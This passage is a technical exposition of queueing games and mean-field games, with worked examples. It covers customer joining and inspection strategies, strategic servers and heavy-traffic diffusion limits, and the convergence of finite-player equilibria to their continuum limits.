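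A planner would choose x to maximise the total net benefit per hour, 5x − 20x/(10 − x). The maximum is about 6.8, at about 3.7 customers an hour. One more customer an hour adds 200/(10 − x)² to the total cost of time in the system, but that customer bears only 20/(10 − x) of it. At the equilibrium, these amounts are 12.5 and 5, so each customer imposes a cost of 7.5 on others. A toll of 1.84 would reduce the flow to the planner's level. Customers would still have no net benefit, because the toll revenue would equal the welfare gain.

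### When customers can see the queue

Pinhas Naor analysed the version in which customers can see the queue in 1969, in the paper that began the study of strategic queueing. Someone who finds n people in the system expects to spend (n + 1)/10 hours there, at a cost of 2(n + 1). With a reward of 5, joining is worthwhile only if at most one person is present. Customers therefore follow a threshold rule, and the number in the system never exceeds 2. In general, the limit is Rμ/C rounded down, where R is the reward, μ the service rate and C the cost of an hour in the system.

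Later arrivals go to the back of the queue and cannot delay customers already in it. A customer's best rule is therefore the same whatever strategy the others use, and finding it does not require solving for a fixed point.

Naor showed that the planner's limit is no higher than the customers' own, and that a suitable toll makes the two limits equal. In the example, the planner would admit people only when the server is idle. A toll of 2 would achieve this, since a customer who found one person present would have to pay 2 and spend time worth 4 to get a reward of 5.

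| | Customers served per hour | Average time in system | Welfare per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden queue, equilibrium | 6.0 | 15 min | 0 |
| Hidden queue, planner | 3.7 | 9.5 min | 6.8 |
| Visible queue, equilibrium | 7.3 | 9.3 min | 13.8 |
| Visible queue, planner | 5.5 | 6 min | 16.4 |

In this example, showing customers the queue is worth more than hiding it and controlling how many join. Customers who see the queue join when the server would otherwise be idle and go home when it is busy, which is impossible when they join with a fixed probability.

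### Paying to look at several queues

When there are many queues, inspecting them all takes effort. In *The Supermarket Game*, Xu and Hajek (2012) study customers who choose how many queues to inspect. On average, each of N servers can serve one customer per unit of time, and λN customers arrive, with λ below 1. A customer inspects L randomly chosen queues and joins the shortest of them. Each customer tries to minimize the time spent in the system plus a fixed amount for each queue inspected.

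Let r_k be the share of queues with at least k customers. If everyone inspects L queues, then as N goes to infinity the shares follow the Kolmogorov equation

dr_k/dt = λ(r_{k−1}^L − r_k^L) − (r_k − r_{k+1}).

The chance that all L inspected queues have at least k customers is r_k^L, so the first bracket is the chance that a newcomer joins a queue with exactly k − 1. The second bracket is the share of queues with exactly k customers, which fall below k when someone leaves. In the long run both sides are zero, and adding the equations gives r_k = λ·r_{k−1}^L, with r_0 = 1.

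Inspecting even one extra queue makes long queues much rarer. At λ = 0.9, 59% of queues have five or more customers if everyone picks a queue at random, but only 4% do if everyone inspects two. The table shows the average time in the system, in multiples of the average service time.

| | Others inspect one | Others inspect two |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inspects one | 10 | 3.35 |
| Customer inspects two | 5.26 | 2.61 |

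Inspecting a second queue saves 4.74 when nobody else does it and 0.74 when everybody does. If each inspection costs 1, neither pattern is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, about 68% of customers inspect two queues, the rest inspect one, and every customer's total cost is 4.87. If everyone inspected two, it would be 4.61.

People inspect too few queues because they ignore the benefit to others. A customer who finds and joins a short queue makes it longer for whoever comes next, but also avoids adding to a longer one. Xu and Hajek prove that the net effect on others is positive in the limit, so customers never inspect more queues in equilibrium than a planner would want.

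This result can fail when there are few servers. Suppose there are two, and λ is still 0.9. A customer who inspects both queues while everyone else chooses at random spends an average of 5.26 in the system, as in the limit. If everyone inspects both, the average is longer than 5.26, whereas in the limit it would fall to 2.61. Xu and Hajek prove that it is longer by comparing this system with one in which two servers share a single line. The shared line has the same average time of 5.26, and separate lines are worse because one server can be idle while people wait for the other. When only one customer inspects both queues, that customer benefits from how uneven the others' random choices make them. With two servers, this benefit outweighs the gain from better balance when everyone inspects both. Customers who inspect only one queue are never worse off when others inspect more, however many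 servers there are.

### Why there can be several equilibria

An extra inspection helps when the L queues already inspected all have at least k customers and the extra one has fewer. If r_k is the fraction of queues with at least k customers, the chance of this is r_k^L(1 − r_k), which is greatest when r_k = L/(L + 1). In a lightly loaded system, r_k is below that level for every k above 1, so more inspection by others lowers r_k further and makes an extra inspection less valuable. Xu and Hajek show that inspection by others always has this effect if λ² ≤ ½, meaning servers are busy at most 71% of the time, and that the equilibrium is then unique.

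In an extremely busy system, almost every queue may have at least two customers. When others inspect more queues, short queues become more common, so inspecting one more is more likely to find one. With λ = 0.999 and an inspection cost of 0.0148, there are equilibria in which everyone inspects the same number of queues, for each number from 19 to 24, and others in which customers mix two neighbouring numbers. The total cost is about 2.95 if everyone inspects 19 and 2.88 if everyone inspects 24, so the choice of equilibrium matters little here. At λ = 0.99, the equilibrium is again unique.

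Xu and Hajek also prove that an equilibrium of the limit is an ε-Nash equilibrium when N is large enough, but they do not estimate how large N must be. They caution that N is the number of queues, not players. Even a game with two servers has an endless stream of customers, so it differs from the N-player games that mean-field theory usually approximates.

### When some customers always find the shortest queue

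Bu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Approximations for a Queueing Game Model with Join-the-Shortest-Queue Strategy*, model a system with both informed and uninformed customers. Each of N queues has its own stream of uninformed customers, who decide whether to join without seeing any queue. A separate stream of informed customers sees all the queues and joins the shortest. When N is very large, some server is always idle, so informed customers never wait.

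Let x be the number of ordinary customers who join each queue per hour, and let s be the number of informed customers per queue per hour. With a service rate of μ, an ordinary customer's average time in the system is

(1 + s/μ)/(μ − x).

Suppose the reward and costs are as before, μ = 10, s = 2, and 7 ordinary customers an hour come to each queue. In equilibrium, 5.2 of them join, compared with 6 if there were no informed customers. Ordinary customers again have no net benefit, while each informed customer gains 3, so welfare is 6 per queue per hour. A planner would admit only 3.1 ordinary customers an hour to each queue, which would raise welfare to 10.7.

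The approximation requires that at least one server is always idle. In this example's equilibrium, each server is idle 28% of the time. If the queues were independent, all servers would be busy at once 52% of the time with two queues, 4% with ten and 0.1% with twenty. These figures are only a rough guide, because informed customers make the queues dependent on each other. Bu and colleagues prove that the limit model's equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium for large N, but they give no rate of convergence, and their numerical experiments use only the limit model.

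Their proof also mistakenly claims that each ordinary customer does better in equilibrium than if all of them changed their joining probability. In fact, everyone who joined would gain if fewer people did. The conclusion still holds, because a single customer who deviates hardly affects the queue, and in equilibrium joining and going home are almost equally good.

### When company is welcome

In *Mean-Field Game Approach to Admission Control of an M/M/∞ Queue*, Wiecek, Altman and Ghosh (2015) study a queue in which customers benefit from congestion. Their example is a television programme broadcast to mobile phones. The transmission costs the same however many people watch, so each viewer's share falls as the audience grows. Nobody has to wait, since there is a server for every customer. People see the size of the audience when they arrive and decide whether to join.

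The best response is to join only if enough others are already there, which is the opposite of Naor's rule. The monotonicity condition fails because joining becomes more attractive as more people join.

Suppose that 5,000 potential viewers arrive each hour and those who join stay for 6 minutes on average. If everyone joins, the audience settles at 500. With an audience of x thousand, each viewer pays 1/(0.2 + x) per hour. The size of an audience this large is nearly deterministic, so the analysis uses a fluid limit.

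The expected penalty for joining depends on what later arrivals do. For a person who joins an empty audience, it is 0.25 if all later arrivals join, because the audience soon grows, and 0.5 if none do. When watching is worth 0.3, joining an empty audience makes sense only if others will follow. Every threshold between 0 and about 316 viewers is then an equilibrium. With a threshold of 250, for example, a person who sees 240 viewers expects the audience to shrink and stays away, while one who sees 260 expects it to grow and joins.

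The outcome depends on the initial audience and on which equilibrium people follow. For an initial audience of 200, the possibilities are as follows.

| Value of watching | Best long-run outcome | Equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.143 | Nobody joins | Nobody joins |
| 0.143 to 0.187 | Everyone joins | Nobody joins |
| 0.187 to 0.347 | Everyone joins | Either |
| Above 0.347 | Everyone joins | Everyone joins |

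Wiecek and colleagues define the price of anarchy for this game as the best achievable net benefit divided by the net benefit in the worst equilibrium. It is always either 1, when every equilibrium is optimal, or infinite, when people should join but may all stay away. The measure covers only the long run, so it leaves out the losses of early viewers, who might have to join at a cost above 0.143 before the audience was large enough.

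Wiecek and colleagues also consider telling people only whether the audience exceeds some number. If the number is well chosen, this signal does as well as full information, but it cannot remove the bad equilibria.

Each equilibrium of the fluid model is provably an ε-Nash equilibrium when the arrival rate is high enough. The proof concerns the expected cost to one viewer during a short stay, so it does not imply that a finite audience behaves like the fluid one forever. If the threshold is above zero, chance departures will eventually take the audience below it, after which nobody joins and the audience disappears. For a large audience well above the threshold, this would take an extremely long time.

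### Computing a stationary equilibrium

Most queues do not have such simple formulas. *Computing Stationary Equilibria in Measure-Dependent Markov Systems* (Dong, Light and Tong, 2026) covers queues where customers respond to a few summary statistics, such as the mean wait. Given a guess a for these statistics, the method fixes customers' behaviour at their response to a and computes the long-run state of the queue. Let G(a) be the statistics in that state. A stationary equilibrium is a solution of a = G(a).

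Updating customers' behaviour at every step, as a shortcut to avoid waiting for the queue to settle, can fail to converge. Dong and colleagues give a two-state example in which this method ends up alternating between 0.79 and 0.21, although the equilibrium is ½. Iterating on G instead halves the error in every round.

Iterating on G can fail too. Suppose a server handles 10 customers an hour, and 9 − 20a customers an hour arrive when they expect to wait a hours before service. If they expect no wait, 9 an hour arrive and the average wait is 54 minutes. If they expect 54 minutes, nobody comes, so the guesses alternate between 0 and 54 minutes forever. With damping, each guess moves only part of the way to the wait it produces. If it moves 25% of the way, the guesses after zero are 13.5, 11.4, 10.1 and 9.5 minutes, and they converge to the equilibrium of 9 minutes.

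The main application is the *G/G/c queue*, which has c servers and allows general distributions for both service times and the gaps between arrivals. Dong and colleagues assume that very long service times are rare and that the servers can keep up even when arrivals are most frequent. They prove that an equilibrium exists under these assumptions and some technical conditions. The equilibrium is unique if customers respond to a single measure of congestion and come less often when it rises. Damped iteration then converges to it, as long as the damping strengthens over time at a suitable rate.

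Where these conditions are hard to check, we can minimise the squared gap between a and G(a) by gradient descent. This requires the derivative of G, which has no formula in most queues. Dong and colleagues estimate it from the simulation by tracking how much each customer's wait would change if a changed slightly. Whenever the system empties, earlier changes no longer affect waits, so the tracked effect returns to zero and errors don't accumulate. With N independent simulation runs, the mean squared error is of order 1/N, provided each run's length grows in proportion to log N.

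These results are theorems about the algorithms, and the paper does not simulate a particular G/G/c queue. The model assumes how customers respond to congestion instead of deriving their response from their costs, so equilibrium means only that their expectations are correct. Whether their response is optimal depends on how the modeller chose it.

### Letting simulated customers adapt

Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton (2026), in *Discrete Event Population Updates*, find strategies by simulating customers who copy what has worked for others. The standard approach simulates the queue for a fixed mix of strategies, estimates each strategy's cost, adjusts the mix and starts again. Their method instead adjusts the mix during one long simulation. Each time a customer leaves, it updates the estimated cost of that customer's strategy, and strategies with below-average costs become slightly more common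 among future arrivals.

They tested it on Naor's visible queue, with a service rate of 20 and penalties of 1.5 for going home and 1 for each hour in the system. Naor's formula gives a limit of 30. The simulated population could choose any even limit from 2 to 80, and everyone ended up using 30.

The method is more useful for *jockeying*, or switching between queues, where no formula is available. In one example, students look for seats on two floors of a library. Some try the first floor for up to 3 minutes and then the second for up to 9, while others start on the second floor and wait up to 6 minutes on each. With walking times included, the standard approach finds an equilibrium in which about 56% start on the first floor, but it needs long simulations. With only 200 students per round, it gives 50%. The single-run method reached similar precision tens of times faster.

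The result can depend on how the population adapts. In simulations where a fixed number of individuals copied one another, the population often ended up using a single strategy instead of the equilibrium mix. Knight and colleagues suggest this happens because a strategy that dies out by chance can never return. Their method also needs a modified cost function for hidden queues, because so many customers may join that the average wait becomes infinite.

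Real customers' choices may not settle down either. *Multi-type random game dynamics*, by Vyas, Das and colleagues (2026), models people who arrive one at a time and choose once among three priority classes at different prices, based on what earlier arrivals chose. Some prefer each paid class to the one a step cheaper, but prefer free entry to the most expensive class, so their preferences are circular. The shares choosing each class can then cycle forever. If the other customers avoid the most popular class, even a smaller group with circular preferences can keep the cycle going.

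## Servers that choose their own working speed

In the queueing games so far, only the customers made choices, and the servers worked at a fixed average speed. *Rate Control under Heavy Traffic with Strategic Servers* (Bayraktar, Budhiraja and Cohen, 2017) makes the servers the players. Each of n servers has its own queue, runs close to full capacity, and can slightly adjust both its working speed and the rate at which jobs arrive. Its costs depend on its own queue and on the distribution of queue lengths across all servers. An earlier paper on queues near capacity, *An ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability for strategic customers in heavy traffic* (2015), kept the customers as players.

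The model could describe an online marketplace for computing power, one of the settings Bayraktar and colleagues have in mind. Suppose several hundred operators each run one machine, which receives about 10,000 short jobs a day and can hold up to 100 at a time. An operator can run the machine slightly faster by using more electricity, or discourage some jobs by raising the price. The marketplace fines operators for jobs they turn away when their queue is full. It also charges them for each waiting job, and charges more when queues are long across the marketplace. The best speed for one operator therefore depends on how fast the others work.

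### From a busy queue to a diffusion

A queue is in *heavy traffic* when jobs arrive almost as fast as the server can handle them. Suppose a machine receives an average of 10,000 jobs a day and can complete the same number on average, with both daily totals varying randomly. Each total then typically differs from 10,000 by √10,000 = 100 jobs. If the queue never emptied or filled up, its length would typically change by √20,000, or about 141 jobs, over a day.

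Working 1% faster completes 100 more jobs a day, which is about as large as these random fluctuations. A change of one job a day would make no visible difference, while a change of 10% would keep the queue nearly empty or nearly full most of the time. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore let servers adjust their rates by amounts of order √e, where e measures the volume of jobs:

arrival rate = ae + λ√e, service rate = ae + μ√e.

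The constant a is the same in both rates, so the load approaches capacity as e grows. The adjustments λ and μ can depend on the time, the server's action and queue, and the distribution of all queues. In the marketplace, e = 10,000 and a = 1.

The next step is to divide the queue length by √e, which is 100 here. The rescaled queue moves in steps of 0.01, about 20,000 times a day, and each step is almost equally likely to go up or down. Time is also rescaled, so that one unit is long enough for about e jobs. As e grows, the steps become smaller and more frequent, and the path approaches a *diffusion*, a continuous random path. Its drift, or average rate of change, is b = λ − μ, and its noise has strength σ = √(2a).

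A diffusion by itself could fall below zero or exceed the buffer limit L, which is 1 in the example. The real queue cannot, because an idle server has no jobs to complete and a full queue accepts no new ones. The limit therefore includes two corrections:

X(t) = X(0) + ∫₀ᵗ b ds + σB(t) + Y(t) − R(t).

Here B is Brownian motion, the standard model of accumulated random noise. The process Y starts at zero and grows only when X is at 0, and R does the same at L. Each grows just enough to keep X between the barriers, so X is a *reflected diffusion*. Any unrestricted path determines Y and R uniquely, and the rule that produces them is the *Skorokhod map*.

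Multiplied by √e, the correction Y is the number of jobs the server could have completed while idle, and the correction R is the number of jobs it turned away. If Y rises by 0.5 in a day, the server was idle for about 7 minutes, long enough to complete 50 jobs.

The table shows long-run averages from the diffusion when a machine keeps a constant speed.

| Capacity, jobs a day | Average queue | Unused capacity, jobs a day | Jobs turned away a day |
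|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 42 | 158 | 58 |
| 10,200 | 34 | 231 | 31 |

An exact calculation for the original queue gives 99, 58 and 31 rejected jobs, so the approximation is good at this volume. A 1% increase in speed reduces rejections by 42%, so such small adjustments are worth modelling.

### The limit game

Let ν(t) be the distribution of rescaled queue lengths at time t, which is the mean field. A typical server takes it as given and chooses actions α to minimise

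E[∫₀ᵀ f(t, ν(t), X, α) dt + g(ν(T), X(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ y dY + ∫₀ᵀ r dR].

The running cost f includes electricity and the charge for waiting jobs, and g is a final cost. The last two terms put a price y on idle capacity and a price r on rejected jobs. Both prices can vary with time and with the distribution of queues.

Let V(t, x) be the lowest expected cost still to come for a server with queue x. It satisfies the HJB equation

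−∂V/∂t − H(t, ν(t), x, ∂V/∂x) − (σ²/2)·∂²V/∂x² = 0, with V = g at time T.

Since the server minimises a cost, the Hamiltonian H is now the lowest value of f + b·∂V/∂x over all available actions. The prices of idleness and rejection enter at the two barriers:

∂V/∂x = −y at x = 0, and ∂V/∂x = r at x = L.

To see why, suppose a small amount δ of work arrives when the queue is full. This adds rδ to the server's cost and leaves the queue at L, so a queue of L + δ would have a remaining cost of V(t, L) + rδ. The slope of V at L is therefore r. The same argument applies at zero, where the push is in the opposite direction.

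A solution of the game is a probability distribution ν over entire histories of a queue. If a server responds optimally to ν, the history of its own queue must also have distribution ν. Bayraktar and colleagues work with this condition directly instead of writing a Kolmogorov equation.

A solution exists under two assumptions. The first is that the drift and all the costs are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to changes in the time, the queue length, the action and the distribution. The second is that there is a single best action for every possible slope of V. The proof again applies Schauder's theorem to the guessing loop.

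Uniqueness also requires that the distribution of queues not affect the drift or the prices y and r, and that it enter the running cost in a term separate from the server's action. That term and the final cost must satisfy a weak form of the monotonicity condition, in which the integral may be zero. In the marketplace, suppose the charge is the operator's own queue times the average queue. The integral is then the square of the difference between the average queues under the two distributions being compared, which is never negative, so the condition holds.

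### Returning to n servers

A solution of the limit game gives every server the same rule. At time t, a server with queue x takes the action that minimises f + b·∂V/∂x at (t, x), where ν and V are computed in advance. An operator in the marketplace would need only the time, the length of its own queue and a table of speeds.

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that these strategies form an *asymptotic Nash equilibrium*. As n grows, each server's expected cost tends to V(0, x), where x is the starting queue. A server that deviates cannot lower its cost in the limit, even if it observes the full history of every queue. For any ε above zero, the strategies are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium once n is large enough.

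The proof first shows that the distribution of the n queues converges to ν even if one server deviates, because a single server has a weight of only 1/n. The deviating server's queue then approaches a reflected diffusion in a population it no longer affects. By definition, no strategy in that situation has a cost below V(0, x).

This theorem keeps the two assumptions used for existence and adds two more. All the rescaled queues must start close to the same x, and the distribution of queues must not affect the drift. The drift condition excludes a marketplace in which customers move from operators with long queues to operators with short ones. The existence theorem allows this interaction, but the approximation theorem covers only servers that affect each other through costs. It does not require monotonicity, so if the limit game has several solutions, each one gives its own approximate equilibrium.

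The theorem takes two limits together. As the number of servers n grows, the distribution of queues becomes predictable, and as the volume of jobs e grows, each queue becomes a diffusion. The volume can increase at any rate relative to n. Bayraktar and colleagues know of no earlier work that combines these limits for queues that servers control.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound how much one of 500 operators, each with 10,000 jobs a day, could gain by deviating. The close match in the table above does not provide such a bound either, because it concerns a single queue at a constant speed.

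The result also does not cover other equilibria that the n servers might reach. The theorem proves convergence only for the strategies built from the limit game, although the abstract refers to convergence of "the Nash-equilibrium value". For a related class of games, Bo, Wang and Yu (2025) show in *Mean Field Game of Controls with State Reflections* that approximate equilibria of the finite games can converge only to mean-field equilibria, possibly with randomised actions, and that suitable mean-field equilibria give approximate equilibria of the finite games. However, their players' states are diffusions from the start, so they do not have to derive the diffusion from individual jobs.

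Other extensions change the diffusion itself. Laayoun, Jarni and Missaoui (2025), in *Mean Field Games with Reflected Dynamics*, prove that a solution exists when players can also control the strength of the noise. Servers in the queueing model cannot control the noise, because adjustments of order √e are too small to affect it. *Mean Field Game with Reflected Jump Diffusion Dynamics* (2025) adds jumps and uses linear programming.

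### Replacing the diffusion by a Markov chain

The limit game rarely has an explicit solution. In *A numerical scheme for a mean field game in some queueing systems*, Bayraktar, Budhiraja and Cohen (2018) approximate a solution numerically with the *Markov chain approximation method*, which replaces the diffusion with a random walk on a grid.

Queue lengths on the grid are a distance h apart, and each time step lasts h²/σ². From a point x, the walk moves up by h with probability

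½ + hb/(2σ²),

and otherwise moves down by h. Its average movement per step is then b times the length of the step, and its variance is almost exactly σ² times that length, as for the diffusion. If the walk steps beyond a barrier, it returns at once, and the server pays rh at the top or yh at the bottom.

The computer then runs the guessing loop on this grid, working backward for the best actions and forward for the distribution of queues.

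Bayraktar and colleagues show that this loop is almost a contraction over a short period. Let d be the distance between two guesses and d′ the distance between the results. Then

d′² ≤ q(h² + d²), for some q below 1.

Repeated rounds therefore shrink the gap between successive guesses until it is comparable to the grid spacing, and a finer grid shrinks it further. The proof uses the same random draws for two random walks, so they step in opposite directions only when their drifts differ, and rarely even then.

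The resulting convergence theorem holds only up to some time limit, for which the paper gives no usable value. It also assumes that the game has a unique solution, that the best action varies smoothly enough, and that y and r do not depend on the distribution of queues. Bayraktar and colleagues call convergence over longer periods a challenging open problem. An earlier version of their 2017 paper included a convergence proof for the scheme, but the journal's associate editor found a key error in it.

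The numerical example has L = 1, T = 0.4 and σ = 1, and every queue starts at 0.5. The other inputs are as follows, where m is the average queue.

| Ingredient | Value |
|---|---|
| Drift | 2x + 7α |
| Running cost | (4x − 5m)² + α² |
| Final cost | (4x − 5m)² |
| Price of idleness | 0 |
| Price of rejection | 15 |

Each server's objective favors a queue 25% longer than average but penalizes rejections heavily. The action α ranges from −0.75 to 0.25. The paper lists only these two values, but its theory requires the whole interval between them, because if there were only two actions, they would sometimes tie for best.

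The numerical tests used 15 rounds on each of five grids, with spacing h from 1/5 to 1/25. On the finest grid, which has 250 time steps, a server in the middle of the buffer moves up with probability 55.5% if α = 0.25 and 41.5% if α = −0.75. The coarsest grid's spacing is slightly too large to guarantee that all the probabilities are positive.

The computed costs and average queues changed less and less as the grid became finer. Servers chose α near −0.75 when their queues were almost full and near 0.25 when their queues were well below the limit. After a short initial period, the average queue tended to grow, because the risk of future rejections mattered less as the end approached.

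The monotonicity condition fails in this example, although Bayraktar and colleagues say it "obviously holds". For two distributions with averages m₁ and m₂, the integral is −40(m₁ − m₂)², which is negative whenever the averages differ. Servers here have an incentive to keep longer queues when others have longer queues. The near-contraction could still guarantee a unique solution over a short enough period, but the paper does not show that 0.4 is short enough. The computation is therefore evidence that the loop can converge, but it does not show that the equilibrium it found is the only one.

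### Servers who value idle time

A call-centre worker may welcome idle time, whereas the operator of a machine loses money when it is idle. *Routing and Staffing when Servers are Strategic* (Gopalakrishnan, Doroudi and colleagues, 2014) cites call-centre data in which many calls last almost zero seconds because workers hang up to get some rest. In the paper's model, workers earn a fixed wage, and each chooses a working speed μ to maximise the share of time spent idle minus an effort cost c(μ).

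Suppose one worker receives 8 calls an hour and has an effort cost of 0.004μ². The worker maximises

1 − 8/μ − 0.004μ²,

and so works at a rate of 10 calls an hour and is idle 20% of the time. If only 4 calls an hour came in, the best speed would be 7.9, because there would be less to gain from working faster.

In a large call centre with a shared queue, faster workers finish sooner but also receive more calls. Suppose the system assigns each call to a random idle worker, and everyone is busy a share ρ of the time. Someone who works 1% faster then gains about ρ(1 − ρ) percentage points of idle time, which is 0.09 points when workers are busy 90% of the time and 0.01 when they are busy 99%. The burden of extra effort does not shrink in the same way, so workers in a very busy centre prefer to slow down.

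This undermines a standard staffing rule. If the work would keep 10,000 people fully busy, the *square-root rule* adds about 100 more, which leaves each worker idle only 1% of the time. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which everyone works at the same speed requires a larger surplus that grows in proportion to the number of calls.

The rule for assigning calls also matters. Sending each call to the fastest idle worker penalizes speed, and no symmetric equilibrium exists even with two workers. Always choosing the slowest idle worker also leaves no symmetric equilibrium. A mild preference for slower workers gives a unique symmetric equilibrium and shorter average response times than random assignment. *Behavior-Aware Queueing* (Zhong, Gopalakrishnan and Ward, 2025) studies many strategic servers with limited waiting space.

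Büke, dos Reis and Platonov (2022), in *Many-Server Queueing Systems with Heterogeneous Strategic Servers in Heavy Traffic*, let workers differ in ability and in how much they dislike effort. The mean field is the distribution of working speeds.

They also let extra idle time become more valuable as it gets scarcer, and find that the square-root rule can be optimal again if working without breaks is unpleasant enough. Suppose workers value the logarithm of their idle share. An extra minute of rest is then worth ten times as much to someone who is idle 1% of the time as to someone who is idle 10% of the time. This higher value offsets the smaller amount of rest that faster work brings, so even very busy workers have a reason to keep up their speed.

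## When a finite game is close to its continuum version

Real queues and roads have finitely many users, so a continuum model is useful only if we can learn something about a finite game from its equilibrium. There are two ways this can work. First, the strategy computed from the continuum may be nearly optimal for each of N players when all of them use it. Second, the exact equilibria of the finite games may approach an equilibrium of the continuum as N grows. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) describes these as opposite directions for making the limit rigorous. The answers can differ because players may gain almost nothing by abandoning a strategy that is very different from an exact equilibrium.

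### The ε-Nash argument

Let V(α, π) be a player's expected cost in the continuum from using strategy α when everyone else uses π, and let V_N(α, π) be the same cost in the game with N players. Suppose the two costs never differ by more than δ. If π is a mean-field equilibrium strategy, then for any alternative α,

V_N(π, π) ≤ V(π, π) + δ ≤ V(α, π) + δ ≤ V_N(α, π) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because π is optimal in the continuum, and the other two steps replace one game's cost with the other's. No player can gain more than 2δ by deviating, so π is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2δ. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) uses this argument for games with finitely many states and actions.

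Most of the work is showing that δ shrinks as N grows. In a one-shot game where each player chooses the first of two options with probability m, the players must be *exchangeable*, which combines the homogeneity and anonymity of the standard theory, so that a single function V_N can describe every player's cost. Their noise must also be *independent* so that the law of large numbers applies. The share who choose the first option then typically differs from m by at most 1/(2√N).

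*Individual influence must also vanish* as N grows. A deviator changes the share by at most 1/N, and the others do not react, because the continuum strategy depends only on a player's own state and the time. Finally, costs must *depend continuously on the distribution*. If changing the share by x changes the cost by at most Lx, δ is at most about L/(2√N) + L/N. The first term dominates for large N, so this bound shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√N.

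The true error is often smaller than this. When a road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, the errors from days with more drivers than expected cancel out those from days with fewer. The remaining error is of order 1/N and comes from the driver's own car.

This cancellation fails where the travel time has a kink. Suppose road A always takes an hour, while road B takes 1 + max(0, x − ½) hours when a share x of drivers use it. An even split is an equilibrium of the continuum game. If N drivers each choose a road by tossing a coin, B is slower than A on some days but never faster. A driver who switches to always taking A saves about 0.1/√N hours on average, which is 40 seconds with 100 drivers and just under 4 seconds with 10,000.

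The rate can also be slower than 1/√N when players move through space and respond to the whole distribution of positions. *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* restates a standard bound on how far a player's path in a large finite system differs from its continuum counterpart. The bound is of order 1/√N in one dimension, with an extra logarithmic factor in two, and of order N^(−1/3) in three, because random points cover a space less evenly when it has more dimensions. Halving the bound takes four times as many players in one dimension and eight times as many in three.

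Better rates are possible under stronger assumptions. *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2019) cites a 2014 result in which the error is 1/N.

Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit*, proves an ε-Nash theorem in which a deviator may observe everyone else's position. This helps the deviator little when N is large, because the distribution of positions is already predictable. Neither this theorem nor the argument of Doncel and colleagues requires monotonicity or a unique equilibrium. If the continuum game has several equilibria, each one gives an ε-Nash equilibrium of the finite game.

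### The master equation

It is harder to prove that the finite games' own equilibria converge. In an exact equilibrium of a game with N players, each player's strategy may be *closed-loop*, meaning that it may depend on the positions of all the others. One player's move can then change what everyone else does next, so it is no longer obvious that each player's influence is of order 1/N. The equilibrium also requires N value functions, each depending on all N positions, which satisfy N linked equations called the *Nash system*.

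Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions overcame this difficulty with the *master equation*, the continuous-space counterpart of Guéant's equations for the value at every node and distribution. Its unknown U(t, x, m) is the remaining cost for a player at x when the population's distribution at time t is m. Their argument has three steps.

The first step is to construct U. For any starting time t₀ and distribution m₀, U(t₀, x, m₀) is defined as u(t₀, x), where u and m solve the usual pair of equations. Monotonicity makes this solution unique and keeps U smooth. Without it, two almost identical starting distributions could lead to different equilibria, and U could jump between them.

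The next step is to insert U into the Nash system by giving player i the value U(t, x_i, m_i), where m_i is the distribution of the other N − 1 players. These values almost solve the system. Each other player has a weight of about 1/N in m_i, so the extra second-derivative terms are of order 1/N² per player and add up to an error of order 1/N over all players.

The last step shows that an almost-solution must be close to the true one. If v_i is player i's true value in the finite game, and m_x is the distribution of all N players when their positions are x = (x₁, …, x_N), then

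(1/N)·Σ_i |v_i(t, x) − U(t, x_i, m_x)| ≤ C/N

for a constant C that does not depend on N. Cardaliaguet and colleagues call it surprising that players who observe each other individually should, in the limit, need to know only the distribution.

Their guarantee for the players' paths is much weaker than the one for values. With N players in d dimensions, it bounds the error by a term of order N^(−1/(d+8)), so even in one dimension, halving the bound takes 512 times as many players. The actual paths may converge faster, since this is only an upper bound.

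The convergence step uses only a smooth solution of the master equation, not monotonicity. A sufficiently short game has such a solution even without monotonicity. For longer games, Cardaliaguet (2015) called the problem "completely open without monotonicity condition" in *PDE Aspects of Mean Field Games*.

### Convergence without uniqueness

Lacker's main theorem fills much of this gap. It applies to any sequence of closed-loop ε-Nash equilibria in which N grows and ε shrinks to zero. Every such sequence has convergent subsequences, and their limits are all *weak* mean-field equilibria. The full sequence may not converge, since the players might settle on one outcome when N is even and another when N is odd.

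In a weak equilibrium, the mean field may be random even without common noise. Players respond to what the population has done so far, and their responses reproduce the population's distribution conditional on that history. For example, a crowd may be equally likely to go left or right, and everyone learns the direction at the same time. An ordinary mean-field equilibrium is the special case in which the path of the distribution is deterministic.

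The proof must account for cases where one player's move sets off a large reaction. Lacker shows that, on average, not too many players can have this much influence at once. The theorem assumes that costs and movement vary continuously, that independent random noise affects every player, and that the available trade-offs between movement and payoff form a convex set. If the monotonicity condition and some further conditions on the costs also hold, the weak equilibrium is unique and not random, so all the equilibria of the finite games converge to it. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

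The converse is only partly settled. Every ordinary mean-field equilibrium is the limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria, but Lacker leaves open whether the same holds for every weak equilibrium. Every weak equilibrium is the limit of approximate *open-loop* equilibria, in which players respond to the random shocks to all players but not to anyone's position, so nobody reacts when a player deviates.

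### When finite games select an equilibrium

A food truck will park on a street in an hour, and people are deciding where to walk. Everyone starts at position 0, and independent jolts push them about. If their average position at the end of the hour is m, the truck parks at 4·tanh(m), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Each person incurs a penalty of ½v² per hour for walking at speed v and a penalty of ½r² for ending at distance r from the truck.

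The best plan is to walk halfway to the truck's expected position, so an equilibrium requires m = 2·tanh(m). This equation has three solutions: 0, where the crowd stays in the middle, and 1.92 and −1.92, where it goes to one side or the other.

Staying in the middle is an ε-Nash equilibrium for large N. If everyone plans for a truck at 0 and ignores where the others are, the average position stays close to 0, and so does the truck. But the jolts keep the average from ever being exactly 0. If people can see that it has moved slightly to the right, they expect the truck to park further to the right and start walking that way, which moves the average even further.

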